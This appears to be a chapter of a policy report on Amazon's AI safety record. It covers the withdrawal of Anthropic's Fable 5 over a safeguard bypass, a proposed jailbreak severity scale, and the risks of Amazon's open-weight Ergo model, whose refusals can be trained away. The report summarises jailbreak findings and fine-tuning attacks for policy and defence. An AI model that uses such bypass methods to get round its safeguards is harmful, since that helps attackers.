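The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had no evident reason to flatter Anthropic, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. But the public knows CAISI's verdict only through Anthropic, and the verdict covers the safeguards as a whole, which could still have a weak spot. The research organisation FAR.AI later reported, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that Fable 5's safeguards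 held in a test that broke those of two rival models.

### Why Amazon might have been alarmed

Amazon had to react before any of these results existed. It had used Mythos through Glasswing and knew what the underlying model could do. Two days after Fable 5 went on sale, Amazon's researchers had found that one of the safeguards restricting those abilities sometimes failed, and they could not have known how extensive the problem was. Kahn pointed out that an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in other people's code.

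There had also been a warning before the launch, when the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours. Within days it had extended the jailbreak to tasks that the model carries out in many steps, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the American security think tank CNAS that cites Anthropic's own account of the model. That result is more worrying than Amazon's, because a model would carry out an attack in many steps.

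A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic. The source said the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic eventually built a fix, so it could have offered to start on one sooner. But making and testing the new classifier took more than two weeks, so the company could not have finished it in 90 minutes.

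Amazon was clearly right to tell Anthropic. Telling the government is also defensible when a widely available model might help people break into companies' systems. What Jassy wanted officials to do is less clear. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls, and his reported worry about every laboratory's models sounds more like a general warning than a request to remove one. Amazon stood to lose money from the withdrawal because it had invested in Anthropic and sold Fable 5.

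On the public evidence, the problem Amazon found was worth reporting and fixing, but it did not justify withdrawing the model for everyone. The people deciding on 12 June had no agreed way to distinguish a problem that needs fixing from one that justifies withdrawal.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to repair first. Anthropic's early draft has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

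An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Other public AI models count as existing tools.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill in using AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
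- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A method that a trusted tester keeps secret scores zero, and one that is already public gets the full score.

The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. The assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, because no repair is likely soon or because the technique has already exposed a critical vulnerability in widely used software.

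*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an example at the top of the scale, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack. A simple database attack that any beginner could copy from a tutorial is at the bottom.

The table applies the scale to Amazon's finding as an illustration. One column shows the result if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The other shows the result if the technique would also have helped an attacker find some slightly harder vulnerabilities.

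| Criterion | If weaker models can do the same | If the technique gives a little extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, so scoring stops | Low |
| Breadth | Not scored | Medium: it worked on several programs |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | Medium: simple to use, but with manual work afterwards |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low on 11 June, high once it was public |
| Result | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0 |

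The public evidence favours CJS-0, so Amazon's own alarming discovery would probably get the lowest rating on the scale it was helping to draft. The other column shows how much the rating depends on capability gain. A small change in that score makes the remaining criteria count. By mid-June the score for one of those criteria had risen sharply, because the people arguing that the technique was harmless had described it in public.

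Moussouris argued that the model should be left alone because the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed, but under the draft, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to raise the rating.

Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would give an attacker nothing now, because every scanner detects the vulnerability. Similarly, a jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less serious as competitors release better models, even if Fable 5 stays the same. Amazon's own capability thresholds may also move this way, but Anthropic's draft makes the comparison explicit.

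A shared severity scale does not determine who assigns the scores. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI laboratories listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of what they report and set their own timetables for repairs. In June, Anthropic had the most to lose from a high score and was also best placed to test the finding. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. That would have tested Anthropic's main claim independently.

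CNAS also suggested measuring how dangerous the unlocked material is, how widely the jailbreak works and how easily it spreads, much as Anthropic would. But it would add *depth*, which is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out alone. Depth belongs on the scale because a jailbreak that yields one useful answer leaves most of the work to the attacker, whereas one that keeps working through a long task may let the model do that work.

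By November, the effort had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's original ones.

### The cost to defenders

When Fable 5 returned, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that her prediction had come true. She argued that defenders spend their days on routine coding and debugging, so a classifier that interrupts this work slows down the people it is supposed to protect. Large organisations may get access to Mythos 5, but most will not qualify. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign and open-weight models that the order did not cover.

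The new classifier stops the reported technique almost every time, so she was wrong that nothing could block the behaviour. She was right that blocking it would interrupt other requests too, although outsiders can't tell how many without figures from Anthropic. Most programmers will hardly notice one more interruption per thousand requests, but at one in twenty, many would switch to another model, perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

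Moussouris also warned that other American companies would now make their safeguards too sensitive in order to avoid similar treatment. They have an incentive to do so, because annoying customers a little every day by blocking too much is better than risking the sudden loss of a product over weak safeguards.

### What Amazon checked before selling Fable 5

Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, published the AWS post "Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers" when Fable 5 was about to return to Bedrock. She wrote that when releasing models, AWS considers its responsibilities "to the Internet and society as a whole" as well as to its customers. Anthropic had built the model, so Herzog evidently regards selling another company's model as a form of release. By that reasoning, Amazon's September call for testing and safeguards before release applies to Bedrock too.

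Herzog said that defenders should get powerful models to secure the systems everyone depends on, but that attackers should not get much better abilities before companies, governments and universities have had a chance to protect themselves. She wrote that the guardrails' most important aim was to stop adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". That standard is narrower than blocking every request about security, and by Anthropic's account Fable 5 already met it in June.

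She added that Amazon's AI red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the model's protections. She did not mention Jassy's conversations or explain why the June version had been fit to sell on 9 June.

Amazon has not published a test of Fable 5's safeguards from before that date, though it may have run one. Herzog wrote that AWS had worked with Anthropic and other Glasswing partners to refine guardrails for this class of model, and Anthropic did not name the private organisations that tested Fable 5 before launch. But Herrera and Nolan described Amazon's researchers as testing a "newly released" model, and Kahn reported that it was unclear why they had decided to test it or when they first contacted Anthropic. Amazon's framework covers only Amazon's own models, so it did not require the company to test Fable 5.

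The most likely explanation is that Amazon relied mainly on Anthropic's testing when it listed the model and did its own most thorough test afterwards. Relying on Anthropic was not careless, given the thousands of hours of red teaming. But Amazon's researchers found the bypass within two days of the launch, so they could probably have found it in the two days before if they had been given early access to the finished model. Anthropic could then have trained the new classifier before anyone bought Fable 5.

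Amazon would have lost some business by waiting, because impatient customers could have used Fable 5 through Google's or Microsoft's cloud services or directly from Anthropic. Attackers could have done the same, so a delay at AWS alone would not have kept the model from them. A seller's test can protect the public only if the developer holds the model back everywhere until the test is finished.

Amazon could also have decided on its own to stop selling Fable 5 once its researchers found the problem. It does not appear to have done so before Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. That is consistent with Amazon believing the danger was modest, but less consistent with a warning to the Treasury Secretary.

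Herzog did not promise that AWS would test every frontier model before listing it, or set a level of risk at which AWS would refuse to sell one. But by September 2026, AWS had taken a larger role in the safeguards. When it began selling Fable 5.1, AWS (2026) told customers that Anthropic had designated the model a "Covered Model", a category with extra rules on data retention, safety review and access that apply wherever the model is offered. AWS and Anthropic also built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible customers use such models while keeping their data in a cloud environment they control.

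## Amazon's open-weight model Ergo and releases that cannot be undone

On 1 December 2026, less than eleven weeks after saying that models should be "ready and safe" before release, Amazon introduced Ergo, an *open-weight model*. Anyone can download its trained parameters, run it on their own computers and change it, so Amazon cannot take the release back.

### Ergo's abilities and licence

Amazon designed Ergo to write software and work through long tasks without supervision. Amazon's announcement (2026) gave the examples of turning a design document into a working feature and checking documents against a policy. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time, which lowers the cost of running it, as Gillin (2026) explained in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*. It handles only text but can take in about a million tokens (words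 or parts of words) at once, according to TrustList's *Ergo launch*.

Amazon compared Ergo with other models on seven coding benchmarks. The table shows the percentage scores on three of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the three models to its right are closed.

| | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
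| Amazon's own software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 40.8 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.2 | 60.1 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | 13.1 | 20.8 | 65.2 |

Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's work on models, said Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but "close". That description is generous, since Ergo scored 20 points below Opus 5.5 on Amazon's own tasks. Amazon also ran most of the tests itself. The independent firm Artificial Analysis scored Ergo at 38 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 on its intelligence index, as Gupta (2026) reported in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*.

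The licence lets anyone run, modify, redistribute and *fine-tune* Ergo (train it further on their own data) without a fee, as long as they follow an acceptable use policy. A company that wants to sell access to Ergo needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

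Customers can use Ergo through Amazon Bedrock and Amazon's coding tool Kiro, or download it from the website Hugging Face, as Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*.

### What is known about its safety testing

There is no known severe-risk report on Ergo like the ones Amazon published for Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite. There is also no known statement that Amazon applied its Frontier Model Safety Framework to Ergo, or that an outside group tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. The announcement's table of results covers twelve benchmarks, some with scores from independent leaderboards, but all of them measure useful work, not safety.

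The framework should cover Ergo, which Amazon built itself and advertises as a "frontier open-weights model". Amazon may well have run all the required tests. A few lines in the model's documentation might be enough to keep Amazon's promise to publish information at launch.

A fuller report may still come, since the one for Nova 2 Lite came out a month after the model. That delay was tolerable for a hosted model because Amazon could strengthen its filters at any time. If testers found in January 2027 that Ergo helped people plan radiological attacks, as they found with Nova 2 Lite, new filters would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

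The June test of Claude Fable 5 is another reason to want results. Anthropic reported at the time that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Ergo beats both models on all seven coding benchmarks, so it can very probably find them too, although coding scores are only a rough guide to hacking skill. A downloaded copy of Ergo also has no safety classifier to get past. Amazon's chief executive reportedly thought the June finding worth raising with the US government, so it would be odd if the company had not checked Ergo for the same behaviour.

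### Which safeguards survive a download

A company that hosts a model can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. Amazon could no longer do this with Ergo by 3 December, when at least four other companies were selling access to it, according to *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Amazon could remove Ergo from Bedrock and Hugging Face, but the other copies would keep working.

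The table compares what each of the main safeguards Amazon lists for its models can do on Bedrock and in a downloaded copy.

| Safeguard | On Bedrock | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous material from the training data | Works | Works, unless someone trains the material back in |
| Training the model to refuse | Works | Works until someone trains it away |
| Making it harder for customers to undo safety training | Amazon can control how customers train the model | Only resistance built into the weights remains |
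| Filtering requests and answers | Works | Gone, unless the user adds filters |
| Monitoring for misuse | Limited | Gone |
| Fixing newly reported jailbreaks | Amazon can update the model | Old copies stay as they are |
| Protecting the weights from theft | Pointless after publication | Pointless after publication |

Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon its best mark for the safeguard in the last row, protection against theft, but that safeguard is irrelevant to a model whose weights Amazon gives away. Monitoring is limited even on Bedrock because, as TrustList noted, Amazon serves Ergo there with "zero data retention".

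Without monitoring, the remaining safeguards have to be much better. On a private server, nobody counts jailbreak attempts or closes the account of someone who keeps trying, so even a jailbreak that rarely works will eventually succeed.

Most attackers wouldn't bother with jailbreaks, because training the refusals away is easier. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20.

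Doing this to Ergo would cost much more. Its smallest official file is 626 gigabytes, and the smallest setup in the guides to running it is a server with eight specialised chips, which sells for $400,000 to $500,000, Gupta reported. A laptop isn't enough, but people can rent such servers, and only one person has to do the training. Once that person uploads the altered model, others can download it with the refusals already removed.

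The acceptable use policy is weak protection for the same reason. It gives Amazon grounds to act against a business that breaks the rules, but the licence won't deter someone planning a cyberattack. Amazon has more power over large hosting companies because it could make filters a condition of their separate agreements, but small hosts and private users don't need such an agreement.

### How to test a model that anyone can change

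Ergo therefore has to meet a higher standard of "ready and safe" than a hosted model. Under its framework, Amazon assesses whether a model is safe with its safeguards in place, but an open-weight model has to be safe even after a determined person has removed as many of them as possible.

OpenAI tried to answer that question before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues described the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both areas. It was slightly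 better at biology than other open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier.

This is a much better test than checking whether the published model refuses, but it depends on OpenAI's researchers being at least as skilled as future attackers. Attackers will also have years to work on the model, with better tools than the researchers had. A developer should therefore leave a wide margin below any danger threshold. Amazon's framework has no such margin. Amazon rents out the computers that such a test needs, so it has the resources to run one on Ergo.

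### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

One safeguard on Amazon's list, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model, has a good chance of still working after the model's weights are published. If a model never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusals won't reveal the method.

The best evidence for this comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to restore the knowledge, as an attacker might, by training the models on such text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after the main training. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

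The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. This weakness matters more for Ergo because it can take in several textbooks at once and Amazon designed it to work as an agent. Ergo also has about 160 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a more capable model may be better at inferring the information missing from its training data.

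Anthropic's results were more modest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reported that filtering a model's training data lowered its score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The model knew little about the subject even without filtering, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model of Ergo's size.

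### What filtering did to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot filtered training data on a far larger scale when it built Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo's closest open-weight rival, removing cyberattack material to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

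Without filtering, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over the old one. Filtering cut that gain by about a sixth, to 48 points. The model now fails about one task in five instead of one in ten, which is a nuisance for attackers, but the filtered Kimi is still far more useful to them than the unfiltered models of a generation earlier.

Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for biology because hacking depends less on specialised facts. A model that can find and fix a bug in a large program already has most of the skills needed to exploit one. Moonshot could have removed those skills too, but only by making Kimi worse at programming, which is what its customers want it for. Amazon has the same problem with Ergo.

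Moonshot seems to have handled two things better than Amazon. It published a hacking score with and without the safeguard, whereas no such score is known for Ergo. It also put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October, twelve days before publishing the weights on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That is a short gap, but it gives people some time to find a serious problem while the developer can still withhold the weights. Amazon put Ergo on sale and published its weights on the same day.

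### The case for publishing the weights

Amazon's main argument is about control. It wrote that customers want to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. A hospital could use Ergo on patient records without sending them to anyone. The hospital could also search its own software for vulnerabilities without a classifier misclassifying its engineers as criminals, which was Moussouris's complaint about Fable 5. A government order also could not suddenly take Ergo away from customers, as one did with Fable 5 in June.

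Privacy and control cost money. Gupta cited a test in which running Ergo privately cost about twice as much as using it on Bedrock. Companies that rent Ergo from another host to save money are again sending their data to someone else.

Open weights also help outside researchers. With Ergo, unlike Nova 2 Lite, they can read all of the model's reasoning, examine its internal workings and repeat any experiment on the same version. They don't need Amazon's permission, and Amazon doesn't get to choose which results they publish. If Amazon underestimated Ergo's abilities, outsiders have a good chance of finding out, though only after the release.

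Amazon also presents Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese models. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, said there was a gap for a capable open-weight model from "a trusted, U.S. based organization" (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). Fried listed American open-weight models from Nvidia, Meta, Arcee AI and Reflection, so the gap is narrower than Wood implied. But Ergo beat every American open-weight model in Amazon's comparison on all seven coding benchmarks. Companies worried about hidden flaws in Chinese models, or about the possible US restrictions that The Rundown AI mentioned, now have a better substitute.

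Publishing Ergo benefits customers more than public safety. People who downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro still have it, so criminals can now choose between two strong models.

### The case against

The argument against publishing a model's weights is that the release cannot be undone. If Amazon misjudges a hosted model, it can fix the problem once someone notices, but the harm from a misjudged open-weight model lasts until defenders have adapted or the model is too old to be useful.

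The expected harm from Ergo is probably small. A hacker who wants a downloadable model would do better with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 17 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. That comparison is less reassuring about biological or radiological weapons, because coding scores and Kimi's hacking score are poor guides to those risks.

Amazon will face a harder decision with a later model. Wood told Fried that Ergo was the first product of a new "production line" and that Amazon had high ambitions for its successors. DeSantis said Ergo was already ahead of the best models from a few months earlier. If Amazon's open-weight models stay only months behind the frontier, in 2027 one of them could match the hacking skills that led Anthropic to keep Claude Mythos off general sale. Amazon would then have to either keep the weights private or publish them and rely on whatever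 safeguards it had built into the model.

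## The government's part in testing and release

No American law required Amazon to get permission before it published Ergo. When Amazon said in September that it expected the industry to work with government on suitable protections, working with the federal government was officially voluntary.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump set up the federal arrangement on 2 June 2026 in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

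Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before public sale. If Amazon planned to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 March 2027, the government could have it from 30 January. The order sets no interval between the partner release and general sale, so Amazon could start selling the model to the public a week or six months after the partners got it. Releasing a model to trusted partners first is much like Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

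The order covers only hacking. Nova 2 Lite gave people meaningful help with planning radiological attacks, but the order would not cover a model with that ability unless it was also strong at hacking. The order also does not set a standard that a model must meet before release, or give officials a new power to stop a release that worries them. Trump added that nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

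Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work. They only have to consult the standards institute that houses CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The order does not name CAISI itself, but CAISI still has a role in practice and examined Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June.

Amazon has no publicly known testing agreement with CAISI. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Amazon joined the institute's research consortium that year, but membership did not give the government access to Amazon's models. Amazon could have let officials test a model since then without announcing it.

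The voluntary framework is secret. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to it at the White House on 4 August, according to Fortune (2026), which did not name Amazon among them. The administration decided not to publish which models the framework covers or what its thresholds are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in an earlier Fortune article (2026), called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release the details.

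Keeping the test questions secret is defensible, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify hiding what companies have agreed to do. Outsiders can't tell whether Ergo was a covered model, or whether any official looked at it before Amazon made its weights permanently public.

### Is it licensing in practice?

A licensing system requires permission before release and punishes anyone who releases a model without it. The text of the June order creates no such system, and critics base their argument on what the government did next.

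Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe this should become "the long-term default".

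The second case mattered more to the argument than the first, because Anthropic had been quarrelling with the administration for months and officials might have singled it out. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the treatment of GPT-5.6 to show that they had not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that a supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of advance approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the August framework "voluntary" in name only. The two think tanks come from different political traditions, so the criticism does not come only from the president's opponents.

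The argument depends on an implied threat. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product in one afternoon will think hard before refusing a request to wait, even if officials don't mention export controls.

Against this, the legal publication Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* also read the disclaimer as a real refusal to create an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new medicines in the United States. But it added that a workable mandatory system would need a government test of dangerous ability, so a later administration could build on such a test.

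The legal objection is right about a formal permit system but less convincing about what happened in June. Export controls rest on a statute, even if their use against Fable 5 was open to challenge. Fable 5 was also back on sale in under three weeks, and few companies would spend months in court defending a model that will be out of date by the time they win.

The government has an informal power to delay a release. This is weaker than licensing, because if a company refuses, the government must find a legal tool that fits. It can also be worse for the company, since a proper licensing system has published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual cases without clear rules.

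Amazon is exposed to this power mainly as a seller of other companies' models. Its own models have trailed the frontier, which makes them less likely to alarm the NSA, but a government order can force models off Amazon Bedrock overnight. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to want published rules, whether or not it favors strict ones.

### State law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to disclose information. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the role outside evaluators played. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state doesn't choose the tests or approve the model. The maximum penalty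 is $1 million per violation.

Ergo probably falls short of the 10²⁶ computing operations at which most of these duties begin. A common estimate is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters at a time. If Amazon trained it on 40 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of this kind, the total is

6 × (55 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

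That is about an eighth of California's threshold. To reach it, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens, or much more training after the first stage. The company may still qualify through another model, perhaps an unreleased one. If it does not qualify, its duty to publish safety results for its models in the United States comes mostly from its own promises.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No American law has come closer to Amazon's rule that models should be released when they are safe. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter article, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of the text with wording close to California's. The final version, due to take effect in January 2027, requires companies to report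 incidents within 72 hours and lowers the maximum penalty from $30 million to $3 million.

Trump tried to discourage state AI laws in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's requirements stayed in force.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. Companies whose models carry "systemic risk" have extra duties, including safety testing and incident reporting. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) contrasted these binding duties with Trump's voluntary framework.

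The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By the estimate above, Ergo would be just over the Act's threshold, but it would be under if it was trained on 25 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion. This matters because the Act exempts open-weight models from some of the documentation duties only if they don't pose systemic risk.

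Amazon also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Following the code is a voluntary way for a company to show that it meets its mandatory duties. The safety chapter requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess the model and send a report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release. The developer must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

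The code requires developers to consider four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework has no threshold for either of the last two. So for any model above the European threshold, Amazon has agreed to examine two risks that its own published rules leave out. The reports go to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders cannot see how well Amazon does this.

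The table compares what each set of rules demands of a developer whose model is covered.

| | Testing | Publication | Incident reporting | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 federal framework | Voluntary; hacking only | None known | None known | No, according to the order |
| California, SB 53 | Developer chooses its methods and must describe them | Framework and a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
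| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | 72 hours | No |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Required, including adversarial testing | Summary of training data; safety reports go to the AI Office | Required; under the code, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No |

None of these governments requires Amazon to get approval before releasing a model. The European Commission can, however, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model after release, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or about $21 billion for Amazon. That gives Amazon a far stronger reason to be careful than California's $1 million penalty does. Amazon could withdraw a Nova model from Bedrock, but it could not recover copies of Ergo.

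The Californian and European duties both fall on the company that develops a model, so when Amazon sells Claude, Anthropic has to do the testing and reporting. The law therefore leaves the same gap as Amazon's own framework, which does not cover other companies' models.

### Trump's response to the safety warnings

On 14 September, three days before Amazon issued its statement, Trump dismissed the fears behind the dispute, calling the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. ABC News reported the remarks in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

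They rarely have, which suggests that these executives either expected to survive the rules or took the danger seriously. It doesn't suggest a hoax. In the same series of posts, Trump took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He rejected rules but kept the freedom to intervene, which is close to what critics of informal licensing had described.

Amazon did not call for a slowdown or a law, so its statement did not conflict with his view. But the company did speak of risks, so it did not endorse his view either.

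Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson had arranged to meet AI executives at the White House on 29 September. Johnson wanted to discuss what companies should do to keep AI safe and "what role, if any, the government has to play in that". He urged them to regulate themselves and ruled out a moratorium because he thought it would give China the lead, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026).

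Amazon's founder and executive chair, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch, but *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) does not name the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Bezos also helped found a separate AI company, Project Prometheus, so it is uncertain whether he was there to speak for Amazon.

### An accord without Amazon

The lunch produced a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police", according to the Associated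 Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the voluntary AI safety pact. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Mark Zuckerberg drafted the text, Jensen Huang helped gather support, and the pact contains no penalties or timetable. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

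Amazon has given no known reason for staying out. It could have argued that the accord was for the leading AI laboratories, although Nvidia, best known for chips, signed it. It could also have thought the document too thin to be worth signing. Amazon had already made similar promises at the White House in 2023. O'Brien and Miller noted then that the companies had not settled who would audit them or hold them to account, and the new accord has much the same weakness.

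Still, signing the accord would have required little of Amazon, and it would have added something. The accord calls for board oversight, for which Stelling and colleagues had given Amazon's framework a score of zero. Amazon had warned only twelve days earlier of risks if the industry did not act collectively, yet it did not join the six companies that took this collective, if weak, step.

### What Amazon has lobbied for

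Amazon's lobbying shows its attitude to government better than one sentence from a spokesperson does. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

Companies can reasonably complain that following 50 different sets of state rules would be expensive and might not make anyone safer. But the proposal did not replace state laws with a national safety standard. If it had passed, California could not have enforced SB 53, and developers might have had no binding American rules on testing or incident reporting for a decade. The proposal is hard to reconcile with Amazon's wish to work with government on protections, unless Amazon meant only the federal government and only voluntary measures.

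Amazon has also worked through trade groups. Chamber of Progress, which counts Amazon among its corporate partners, criticised SB 53 while California was considering it. This is weaker evidence of Amazon's own position, because the group also represents other companies and its partners do not control its positions.

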